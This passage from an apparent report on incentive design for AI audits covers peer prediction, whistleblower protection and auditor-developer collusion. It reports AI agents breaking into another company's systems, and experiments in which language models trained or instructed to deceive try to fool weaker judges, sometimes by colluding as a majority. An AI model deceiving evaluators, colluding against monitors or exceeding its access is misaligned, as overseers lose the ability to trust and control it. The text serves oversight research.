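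An auditor who has done the work may also gain by hiding what she found. In the standing example, when she has a flag, there is a 53% chance that her partner has one too, so she reports it. But if only 5% of systems are faulty, the chance falls to 39%, because a larger share of flags are mistakes that her partner probably didn't make. She is then more likely to match her partner by reporting "no fault". The rule therefore discourages auditors from reporting the surprising findings that the designer most wants to hear about.

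This can happen even when bad news is fairly common. In an example from Miller and colleagues, half of all products are good and satisfy 85% of buyers, while the other half satisfy only 45%. A dissatisfied buyer still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. If the website pays her for matching the next review, she can expect to earn more by writing a positive review.

### Scoring what a report predicts

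Peer prediction pays a reporter according to how her reports relate to other reporters' reports, so it does not require knowing the truth. In the version by Miller and colleagues, a central office uses each auditor's report to calculate how likely another auditor is to flag the same system. It then pays the first auditor using a proper scoring rule, which scores that probability against the other auditor's actual report.

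Suppose again that 5% of systems are faulty. The office predicts a 39% chance that an auditor's partner has a flag if she reports one herself, and a 6% chance if she reports "no fault". It charges her $1 million times the square of the prediction's error. An auditor with a flag believes that 39% is right, so she expects to pay about $239,000 if she reports it and $351,000 if she hides it. She doesn't have to do this arithmetic herself. She reports the flag even though her partner will probably disagree, because the office's predictions account for flags being rare.

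Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, since each auditor does best by being honest if she expects the others to be. The office can multiply all payments until they cover the cost of testing, or add a constant to them so that auditors are willing to take part. With three or more auditors, it can have them fund each other's payments in such a way that no auditor's report affects her own contribution.

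If auditors report in sequence and the office scores each report against the next, the last auditor has no successor and so no reason to be honest. The auditor before her then can't rely on her report and loses the incentive to be honest too, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues suggest keeping the last three reports secret until all are in, and scoring those three auditors against each other in a ring.

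A harder problem is that the office must know how common faults are and how often auditors err. Suppose it assumes that 10% of systems are faulty when only 2% are. It predicts that a second auditor has a 53% chance of flagging a system if the first flagged it, and a 7% chance if the first reported it clean. The true chance after a first flag is 23%. Since 23% is closer to 7% than to 53%, an auditor who has found a problem does better by reporting the system clean. A regulator will rarely know the true fault rate, and may have ordered the audits partly to learn it.

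### Subtracting agreement across unrelated tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, studied crowdsourcing, in which many people label images or grade each other's coursework. The organiser sees neither the right answers nor how hard anyone worked. Their method works without an estimate of how common each answer is, but each person must do several tasks.

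For auditors, the score is how often two of them agree about the same system, minus how often one auditor's report on a system matches the other's report on an unrelated system. Agreement across unrelated systems can only come from general habits, such as rarely flagging anything, so the subtraction removes the reward for those habits.

Careful auditors flag 12.5% of systems, so their reports on unrelated systems agree with probability 0.125² + 0.875² = 78.13%. Their score is

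0.8825 − 0.7813 ≈ 0.10.

| What both auditors do | Agreement on the same system | Agreement across unrelated systems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test carefully and report honestly | 88.25% | 78.13% | 0.10 |
| Always report "no fault" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flag every system | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Separately flag 12.5% at random | 78.13% | 78.13% | 0 |

The method also lets the regulator pay much less to get auditors to test. Testing now raises the score by 0.10, whereas it raised the chance of agreement by only 0.0075 when the regulator simply paid for agreement, so about $790,000 per point is enough to cover the $80,000 cost. At that rate, an auditor with a careful and honest partner loses about $640,000 on average by hiding a flag. She also earns more by reporting her flags when only 5% of systems are faulty, which was not true under the earlier scheme.

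### Assumptions that AI audits break

Peer prediction needs many similar tasks. A careful auditor's score on a single system is usually 0, and sometimes 1 or −1. Over ten systems, luck typically moves her average by about 0.14, which is more than the 0.10 she gains by being careful. She would need about 80 systems for her average to be reliably above zero, and the leading developers release far fewer major models than that in a year. But a single audit may contain thousands of similar judgements, such as whether each of a model's conversations shows an attempt to deceive. Peer prediction suits those judgements better than the final verdict on a model.

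The scheme also assumes that auditors make independent errors. Suppose both auditors run the same public tests, miss the same faults and raise the same false alarms. They agree on every system and score 1 − 0.78 = 0.22, more than twice as much as before. If one of them switches to a perfect test, which finds every fault and never raises a false alarm, her score falls to 0.135, so she earns more by keeping the flawed test. AI auditors built on similar models could also share errors.

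Finally, the auditors must not coordinate on something other than the truth. Two auditors could agree to flag the 12.5% of systems with the longest documentation. Careful auditors flag the same share, so nobody could catch the pair by counting flags. The pair would also score 0.22, without paying for testing. Such an agreement would be easy to make because the field is small and evaluators already meet in bodies such as the AI Evaluator Forum. If one feature of a system stood out enough, auditors might coordinate on it without discussion.

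### Checking a few reports instead

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) bases its argument on signals that are easy to observe, such as a document's length. Its example is students who grade each other's essays. Every student can see an essay's length and spelling mistakes at a glance. If the others grade by spelling, a student who reads the essay properly lowers her own score.

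A mechanism that uses only people's reports, with no advance information about how the informative signal is distributed, provably cannot always make honesty the most rewarding equilibrium. It cannot distinguish reports of the informative signal from reports of some other signal. If the informative signal takes effort to obtain and another takes none, then under any such mechanism everyone is better off reporting the effortless one in some cases.

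Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's alternative is to have a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, grade a random sample. The organiser scores the sampled reports against the evaluator's grades and pays a flat amount for the rest, ignoring what the other students said. They proved that adding peer prediction for the unsampled reports doesn't reduce the number of checks needed under any mechanism of this kind that they knew of.

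The standing example shows why. Suppose the trusted checker is as accurate as a careful auditor, and a checked report earns $4 million per point of the score. Testing then earns an auditor about $405,000 per checked report, so checking 20% of reports covers her $80,000 cost whatever the other auditors do. Now suppose the regulator also uses peer prediction, at the same rate, for unchecked reports. Auditors who coordinate on document length earn $875,000 for each unchecked report. The regulator would have to check 63% of reports before the auditors earned more by all being honest than by coordinating, and 75% before a single auditor gained by abandoning the arrangement while the others kept to it.

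The proof is only about the number of checks, because students receive marks instead of money. A regulator who pays in cash also has to consider the size of the stakes. Under the flat-pay scheme, a careful auditor who was unlucky and scored −1 on a checked report would owe $4 million, unless her flat fee covered it. If the auditors didn't coordinate, peer prediction alone would need stakes only a fifth as large.

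Checks can be useful even for questions whose answers nobody knows, because the trusted report doesn't have to be the truth. For example, a team with more time and fuller access could re-examine whether a model would hide its intentions. The team can't see the future either, but its report is useful if it is honest and a better guide than document length. A designer who can find even a few such people should probably use them for random checks and leave out peer prediction. But if the checkers share the auditors' blind spots, the checks will reward the auditors for those too.

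Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a proposal by de Alfaro and colleagues for checking many graders with only a few trusted people. The organiser arranges the graders in layers and uses trusted reports to check only the top layer. Each layer then serves as the standard for the one below. Honesty becomes the only equilibrium, provided that all the graders know which layer they are in.

Evidence on how people respond to peer prediction is mixed. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran what they describe as the first controlled online experiment on such a mechanism, with participants playing a repeated game together in real time. Players coordinated on uninformative answers. Most were consistently truthful without peer prediction, so the scheme seems to have made reports less honest. But answering honestly in the game took about as much effort as answering strategically, while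 an honest audit takes far more effort than a guess, so auditors on flat pay might be less truthful than the players were. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite three other studies in which participants did report truthfully under peer prediction, and report that their own system of random checks worked well in a large class over three years.

### When auditors care about more than their average score

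Peer prediction is usually designed so that honesty raises the average score. This is enough if pay rises in proportion to the score, but a regulator might prefer to give a bonus above some threshold or withdraw accreditation from the worst scorers. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that honesty may no longer be the best choice under such rules.

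Suppose two careful auditors each examine the same two systems, and the regulator subtracts agreement across systems as before. An auditor gets the lowest possible score, −1, if she flags only one system and her partner flags only the other. This happens to honest auditors 0.7% of the time, but never to an idle auditor who always reports "no fault". If the regulator withdraws accreditation only for a score of −1, the idle auditor is therefore less likely to lose it than an honest one.

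One remedy is to turn the score into the chance of winning a fixed prize. If scores run from −1 to 1, an honest auditor who averages 0.10 wins 55% of the time, and an idle one who averages 0 wins 50%. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers winning to losing, but luck decides most of the result. Holding separate lotteries for separate groups of systems and averaging the results makes luck matter less.

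Their better remedy, called enforced agreement, requires each auditor's reports to contain a fixed number of flags. If an auditor reports too few, the mechanism picks some of her clean reports at random and counts them as flags when it scores her. It then pays for simple agreement. If the required number is 12.5% of systems, an auditor who always reports "no fault" agrees with a careful partner about 78% of the time, while an honest auditor agrees almost 88% of the time. A regulator could still act on the original reports, because the altered ones are used only for scoring.

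Zhang, Pennock and colleagues proved that, for questions with two possible answers, honesty under enforced agreement gives each auditor the best chance of passing any threshold if the other auditors are honest and a flag from one makes a flag from another more likely. The proof doesn't extend to questions with more answers. They also simulated 50 workers who each judged 50 of 500 tasks, using patterns of agreement from a real dataset about chemical compounds. Enforced agreement with a threshold bonus achieved a given level of effort for less money than any other method they tried. The simulated workers followed the incentives exactly, so this result is not evidence that people would.

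### Peer prediction among language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to AI models, which can answer thousands of similar questions. Several models answer each question. A further model, which they call the expert and which can be much weaker, then estimates how likely one model's answer is, with and without seeing another's. The model whose answer the expert saw receives

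score = log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer),

where A is the model under evaluation and B is the other model. An informative answer should make the other answer easier to predict.

They proved that, if everyone starts with the same beliefs, answering honestly is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays anyone more. If starting beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts. This is consistent with the 2016 result because, in their model, each participant has a single private answer and participants can't coordinate on a signal that takes less effort to obtain.

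The experiments used about 37,000 questions from 85 subject areas. In one, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This second round of training used an expert model with only 135 million parameters and no answer key. It restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly.

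Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separated honest models from models instructed to deceive. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the expert. The researchers suggest that an expert that can't solve the problem itself has to rely more on the answer it sees, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and gets a lower score. But the advantage varied across pairings of experts and participants, with the honest model outscoring its deceptive twin on 44% to 81% of questions.

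For AI audits, the subject of the questions may matter more than the size of the model. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Whether a safeguard is adequate looks more like a humanities question than a mathematics one. Qiu and colleagues could measure these correlations only because they had the correct answers, which an auditor facing a new kind of question would not have.

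Collusion is another danger. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once they made up at least half of the group. With a much smaller expert, the honest models often still scored higher, but the results were inconsistent when three of the four participants were deceptive. An auditor who compared several copies of one developer's model might easily face a deceptive majority, because training that made one copy deceptive would have made the others deceptive too.

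### Rerunning a single auditor

An AI auditor can examine the same system many times without remembering its earlier answers. In *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, Robertson (2026) uses this to replace the other auditors with reruns of the same one. The procedure also needs a critic to decide when two answers count as the same.

In the simpler version, the AI auditor examines the same system twice. If its two answers differ, it scores −1. If they match, it examines fresh systems, chosen at random, until it gives one the same answer. Its score is then the number of fresh systems it examined, minus one.

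Suppose the AI auditor flags a system, flags it again on the rerun, and then flags none of the fresh systems until the eighth. It scores 7, because it consistently gave an answer that it rarely gives elsewhere. An auditor that always answers "no fault" scores 0, because its answer always matches on the first fresh system. If an auditor has the error rates from the standing example and its errors vary independently from run to run, it scores 0.46 on average and needs about 3.5 runs per score.

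Robertson proved that the average score measures how much the answers reveal about which task the auditor was given. In one equilibrium, the auditor reports honestly and the critic discards nothing relevant, which gives both the highest possible score. The number of runs has no upper limit, although its average is finite. The proof assumes that the AI auditor doesn't adapt to earlier runs, which rules out human auditors and any AI system that can tell it is being rerun. Robertson has not tested the method on real models.

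However, the score doesn't depend on whether the answers are true. An AI auditor that always flagged the one-eighth of systems with the longest documentation would never contradict itself and would score 1 on average, more than twice the careful auditor's score. Robertson's proof avoids this by assuming that the auditor has already examined the system and can only pass on or distort what it found. Scoring auditors without peers removes the need for an agreement between them, but a consistent, irrelevant rule can still score higher than an honest examination.

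## Getting staff and outsiders to report what they suspect

Pay rules and back-checks improve the work of people appointed to look for faults. But an employee, contractor, user or independent researcher may notice a fault first, and usually none of them has to report it. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives, months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, which cites The New York Times and which Constantin (2026) described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

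### When silence is the best choice

An employee gains from reporting a fault if someone acts on her report and this is worth something to her, either because she gets a reward or because her conscience troubles her less. She loses if her employer identifies her and retaliates. She does better to report when

P(someone acts) × value to her > P(identified) × cost of retaliation.

Suppose an employee values getting a fault fixed at $100,000. If she reports it, there is a 20% chance that her employer will identify her and retaliate, which would cost her $300,000 in lost income. Her expected loss from reporting is $60,000, so she reports only if she thinks the chance that the fault will be fixed is above 60%.

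Retaliation can cost much more than that. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (a non-disparagement agreement). The company backed down after press coverage. If the employee in the example had $2 million to lose, her expected loss would be $400,000, and she would stay silent even if she were certain that someone would act.

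The chance of action also depends on what other employees do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are faulty and one honest employee knows about each fault. Another 20 employees have grudges and report sound systems as faulty whatever happens. A reviewer spends $30,000 on each investigation and gains $100,000 from each fault she confirms, so investigating is worthwhile only if at least 30% of reports are true. If every honest employee reports, 100 of the 120 reports are true and the reviewer investigates them all. If the honest employees stay silent, she receives only the 20 false reports and learns to ignore them. An honest employee who spoke up alone would then run the $60,000 risk without prompting an investigation. Both situations are equilibria, and a company can remain in the silent one for years while its reviewer believes that complaints are baseless.

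Having more witnesses can make it less likely that anyone reports a fault. Suppose one report is enough to get the fault fixed, so each witness would rather someone else took the risk of reporting. In the equilibrium where all witnesses behave alike, the chance that nobody reports is 36% with two witnesses and 57% with ten. A designer should therefore give a named person the duty to report, instead of relying on the number of people who saw the problem.

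### Why investigations should not follow reports too closely

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) showed in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* that a reviewer's promise to investigate every report, meant to encourage witnesses to come forward, can backfire when the person under suspicion can threaten them.

If auditors visit only after a report, a manager who is visited knows that someone reported him. He can therefore threaten to dismiss his engineer if an auditor ever comes. If the threat works, the engineer stays silent, no auditor comes, and the manager never has to dismiss anyone. The auditor can weaken the threat by sometimes ignoring a report and sometimes inspecting without one.

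Suppose that the engineer makes a report 10% of the time, and that the auditor inspects after 50% of reports and 10% of silences. When the manager sees an inspection, the chance that a report caused it is

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.05 / 0.14 = 36%.

If inspections followed only reports, it would be 100%.

The engineer's direct benefit is limited. If the manager dismisses her after any inspection, reporting now raises her chance of dismissal by 40 percentage points instead of 100. But it also raises the chance of an inspection by only 40 points, so unless she values speaking up for its own sake, her gain shrinks as much as her risk. The manager's position changes more. To keep his threat credible, he has to dismiss her after an inspection even if she said nothing. If replacing her costs him $200,000, a threat that silences her completely now costs him $20,000 on average.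 He will drop the threat if hiding the fault is worth less than $20,000 to him.

This protection makes the audit less accurate. Suppose that each of 1,000 cases could produce a report and that 100 of them involve a real fault. Suppose also that employees who feel safe make 100 reports, of which 64 are right, and that an inspection always reveals whether there is a fault.

| Inspection rule | Inspections | Faults found |
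|---|---|---|
| Every report, if employees still dare to report | 100 | 64 |
| Half of reports and 10% of silences | 140 | 36 |
| Every report and 20% of silences | 280 | 71 |
| At random, because nobody reports | 140 | 14 |

The mixed rule finds 28 fewer faults than following up every report and needs 40 more inspections, but it is still much better than inspecting at random after threats have silenced everyone. An auditor who can make 140 inspections finds more faults under the mixed rule if following up every report would scare off more than about 56% of reporters and the mixed rule would scare off none.

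An auditor with more money can follow up every report and 20% of cases with no report, and there is still only a 36% chance that a given inspection was prompted by a report. This requires twice as many inspections, but it is the better rule for warnings about serious danger, where ignoring half of them would be hard to defend. The random inspections that a regulator needs for deterrence can also give informants this cover, as long as visits prompted by reports look the same as routine ones.

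### An experiment with false complaints

The best field evidence for this idea comes from a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports a phone survey of 2,245 workers about harassment by their supervisors. For some workers, chosen at random, the survey used "hard garbling", which automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints whatever the worker said. A worker whose complaint leaked could then plausibly say that the computer had generated it.

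When the researchers asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threatening behaviour. Hard garbling raised these rates by 290%, 271% and 45%, after the researchers had corrected for the automatic complaints. The correction is simple. If the computer records a complaint for 20% of workers at random, and 26% of all records are complaints, then the share of workers who meant to complain is

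(0.26 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 7.5%.

The computer has to do the garbling. In an older method, each worker rolls a die in private and answers "yes" on certain numbers, regardless of the truth. But a worker who fears retaliation can ignore the die and say "no", and if many do this, a "yes" again suggests that the worker is really reporting something.

The experiment measured how many workers complained, but the researchers couldn't check whether each complaint was true. Workers had no reward for lying, though, and the higher rates seem more believable than the tiny ones from direct questions.

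An AI company could use hard garbling in a monthly staff poll, with a question such as "Have you seen anyone skip a required safety test?" The poll would work better as an early warning than as a way to accuse someone. If 2% of staff mean to answer "yes" and the computer records a further 20% as "yes" at random, only 9% of the recorded complaints are genuine, so a recorded complaint shouldn't be grounds for punishing anyone. Reports about AI faults also tend to contain logs and technical details, which can identify the author even if the poll hides her answer well.

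### Rewards, legal protection, anonymity and bounties

Cash rewards raise the value of reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied fraud cases at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, but only 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care also differs from those industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

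Paying informants a share of the penalty would do little for AI safety at present, because many of the dangers that worry employees are legal and lead to no penalty. It could also encourage delay. An employee entitled to 10% would get $1 million from a $10 million penalty this year, but $10 million if she waits until the harm has grown and the penalty is $100 million. A reward that doesn't depend on the penalty, and shrinks the longer she waits after first noticing the fault, would avoid this, though she could lie about when she noticed it.

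Legal protection lowers the cost of retaliation to the employee. Compensation that covered half of her $300,000 loss would reduce her expected loss from $60,000 to $30,000, and she would report if she thought the chance of action was above 30%. But the protection helps little unless she expects to win her case. If she has a 20% chance of proving that the company retaliated, full compensation reduces her expected loss only to $48,000, before legal fees.

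Anonymity lowers an informant's chance of being identified, but leaving out names may not be enough to get her to report. In the Bangladeshi experiment, some workers gave neither their team nor their supervisor's name, and this did not significantly increase reporting. An engineer on a team of five has even more reason to doubt that an anonymous form will protect her. Anonymous reports are also harder to check unless an investigator can reply with questions.

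Fault bounties pay outsiders for each confirmed fault, so they can attract people whom the developer can't fire, but they also attract guesses. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bounty for security faults in January 2026 after a large number of poor reports, many written by AI. Fewer than one in twenty recent reports had identified a real fault. If a developer spends $500 checking each report and only 5% are right, checking costs $10,000 for every real fault, on top of the bounty. The developer might still consider this cheap for a serious fault in a leading AI model, but volunteers who maintain free software often can't afford it.

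### Deterring false reports

The designer could fine people whose reports prove wrong. Suppose a confirmed report earns $100,000. Someone who knows nothing about a system has a 10% chance of being right, so a fine above about $11,000 would deter her from guessing. An employee whose suspicion is 64% likely to be right would still report even if the fine were $170,000. But if the employee also faces the $60,000 risk of retaliation, a fine of just over $11,000 would deter her too. Retaliation already works like a fine on honest and dishonest reporters alike. A regulator should therefore reduce retaliation before adding fines, and should fine only people who knew their report was false.

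Another common safeguard is to wait for a second complaint, but there is often only one witness. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that only 8% of the Bangladeshi teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment had a second victim, so a rule that required two would have missed more than nine in ten of those teams. An AI auditor who receives a single report should look for other kinds of evidence, such as logs, before looking for another complainant.

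Some people report for strategic reasons. A rival may gain millions if an investigation delays a competitor's release, and no reasonable fine would deter it. An employee who expects to lose her job might file a report to make her dismissal look like retaliation. Investigators can deal with the rival by acting only on evidence they can check. The employee is harder to deal with because the law has to protect her from being punished for reporting, but not from being punished for other things she does. An employer that wants to retaliate can then cite misconduct as the reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. An outsider has little hope of working out which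 account is right.

### Safe harbour for outside researchers

Outside researchers don't risk their jobs, but a developer can close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use, which often forbid the kind of probing that reveals faults. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research or suspend the accounts of those who do it. These promises matter most to researchers who expect to embarrass the company, but those researchers can rely on them least if the company alone decides what counts as good faith. Someone outside the company should therefore settle disputes.

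A researcher who finds a fault also has to decide whom to tell. The same trick may work on several companies' models, and publishing it immediately would help criminals before anyone repaired it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed coordinated disclosure, as in computer security. Researchers would file standard reports, developers would run programmes to receive them, and shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone affected. A deadline for publication would also matter, since a developer that can postpone publication forever has little reason to repair the fault quickly.

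### What whistleblower law covers

American law protects most private-sector employees only when they report particular kinds of lawbreaking, and many AI dangers break no law. California's SB 53, a law on leading AI developers, protects certain employees who report a danger even when nobody has broken the law. But according to Sayidali and colleagues, the danger must be "catastrophic", which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A warning in June 2026 that agents might break into another company would probably not have met that threshold. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company who can act on them, but it doesn't list outside auditors. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the act, but reports of lawful dangers remain mostly unprotected.

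Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only to reasonably believe what they report, so an honest mistake would not remove their protection. The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, more than a year after its introduction, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried to pass it quickly in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September.

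A Utah bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on safety and spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

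The fullest account of the case is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its models' internal design to an outside safety researcher. In September, its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones, and about a week later OpenAI dismissed them. Some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt had been chief scientist at Redwood, and METR had hired him to help read the agents' logs.

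OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in an open letter. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told NPR that the researchers had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

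The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping AI models' reasoning readable by humans, but says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information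 to the press.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it was punishing leaks, criticism or both. Disappearing messages make this harder because, while they protect an employee if someone searches her phone, they destroy the record that might have cleared her.

Colleagues can become more cautious without knowing which account is true. If the employee in the earlier example raises her estimate of the chance of retaliation from 20% to 40%, her expected loss rises from $60,000 to $120,000. Getting the fault fixed is worth only $100,000 to her, so she stays silent even if she is sure that someone will act. Korbak says that former colleagues are already afraid to talk to third parties. Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

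OpenAI's January 2026 policy on raising concerns left it unclear whether staff could speak to outside auditors. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026), the policy bans retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith and lets staff go to regulators, police and lawmakers without telling the company first. It also treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information as a possible violation. An employee who answers an auditor's question may be both raising a concern in good faith and disclosing confidential information without authorisation, and an evaluator such as METR is not a public authority.

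Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. One such rule could set up a channel that the company approves in advance and the auditor controls. Both sides would have to produce the channel's record in a dispute. An employee who used the channel could not lose her job for choosing the wrong app, and a company that dismissed her for a real leak would have evidence. The company should not be able to read the record at other times, because it could then identify everyone who reported a problem.

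## Making a deal between auditor and developer unprofitable

Even if an engineer tells the auditor everything she knows about a fault, her disclosure does no good unless the auditor reports it to the regulator. If hiding the fault saves the developer more than reporting it would earn the auditor, the developer can pay the auditor enough to stay silent that both gain.

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper, published as an article in 1986) focuses on such coalitions. His model has a principal who wants the truth, an agent with something to hide, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof about the agent, which she can conceal but not forge. In an AI audit, the regulator is the principal, the developer is the agent and the auditor is the supervisor.

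### What silence is worth

Suppose a developer gains $10 million if a fault stays hidden, and the regulator pays the auditor $1 million for reporting it. Any bribe between $1 million and $10 million leaves both of them better off than an honest report. The deal stops being worthwhile only when

reward for reporting + (chance of exposure × auditor's penalty) ≥ value to the developer of hiding the fault.

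Rules that satisfy this condition are collusion-proof. If nobody would ever expose the auditor, her reward for reporting a fault has to match the full $10 million to keep her honest, ten times the $1 million bounty that was enough to make her work hard. A careful auditor finds a fault in 8% of systems, so these rewards cost an average of $800,000 per audit, ten times the cost of the testing.

Harsher penalties for developers can make a deal with the auditor harder to prevent. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) showed that raising a manager's punishment also raises the bribe he may offer his auditor, and so the cost of preventing collusion. If a new fine doubles the value of hiding a fault to $20 million, the auditor's reward has to double too. Maximum deterrence is therefore undesirable in their model, even when punishments have no limit.

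The regulator also can't tell which auditors would take a bribe, so she has to reward every auditor who reports a fault. Suppose auditors find 80 faults in 1,000 systems, and one auditor in ten is corrupt, so that bribes would suppress eight of the faults. Paying $10 million for each of the 80 costs $800 million, or $100 million for each fault that bribes would have suppressed. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) studies the choice between paying such rewards and letting dishonest auditors take bribes, which weakens deterrence.

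Delaying the release of a leading AI model might cost its developer $1 billion, and no regulator will pay an auditor that much for one finding. The regulator can therefore realistically match the developer's bribe only for smaller faults. For larger ones, it has to make the deal harder to arrange or more likely to be discovered.

### Deals that nobody writes down

In *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, Oliva (2015) studied emissions tests in Mexico City, where a technician could pass a dirty car by testing a clean one in its place. She estimated that at least 9.6% of the owners of old cars paid a bribe, typically about $20.

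A deal can also work without a bribe or even a conversation if the auditor can already see what its customers want, as the owner of a vehicle testing station can. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

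An AI auditor may similarly hope for a contract, a job or continued goodwill from the developer. Suppose a job there would be worth $1.5 million more to her over three years than her present one, and staying silent would give her a reputation for being reasonable that raises her chance of getting it from 10% to 30%. Her silence is then worth $300,000 to her on average, even though the developer has promised nothing.

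A favour of this kind costs the developer nothing extra if it needed the work anyway and simply gives the contract to a friendly auditor. If it pays $1 million for consulting work it doesn't need, and the auditor makes a profit of $200,000, it spends five dollars for each dollar she gains. Banning cash bribes while allowing such contracts would therefore leave open a way of paying her that can be cheaper than a bribe.

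The auditor can also agree with the developer not to investigate. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to include this kind of agreement, which they call ex ante collusion. They find that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

In the standing example, suppose both sides know that a system is faulty, but the auditor has no proof until she tests it. Careful tests would flag the fault 80% of the time, so the developer would pay up to $8 million to prevent them. With a reward of $10 million, the auditor also expects $8 million from testing, but the tests cost her $80,000, so she would earn more by accepting $7.95 million to skip them. A reward above $10.1 million would make testing more profitable than any payment the developer would offer. If the tests had only a 1% chance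 of finding the fault, the reward would have to exceed $18 million. Tests for hidden intentions in AI models are expensive and unreliable, so a regulator should check both that the auditor ran them and what she reported.

### Rewards that the developer cannot see

A developer that knows the auditor's reward can offer a slightly larger bribe. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) showed that a regulator can often reduce the cost of deterring such deals by varying the reward at random and telling only the auditor how much it is.

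In a simplified version, hiding a fault is worth 100 to the developer, and the regulator picks the auditor's reward at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. The auditor accepts a bribe only if it is larger than her reward, so a bribe of b succeeds with probability b/100. If it succeeds, the developer is left with 100 − b.

| Bribe offered | Chance that the auditor accepts | Developer keeps if she accepts | Developer's expected gain |
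|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25% | 75 | 18.75 |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 75% | 25 | 18.75 |
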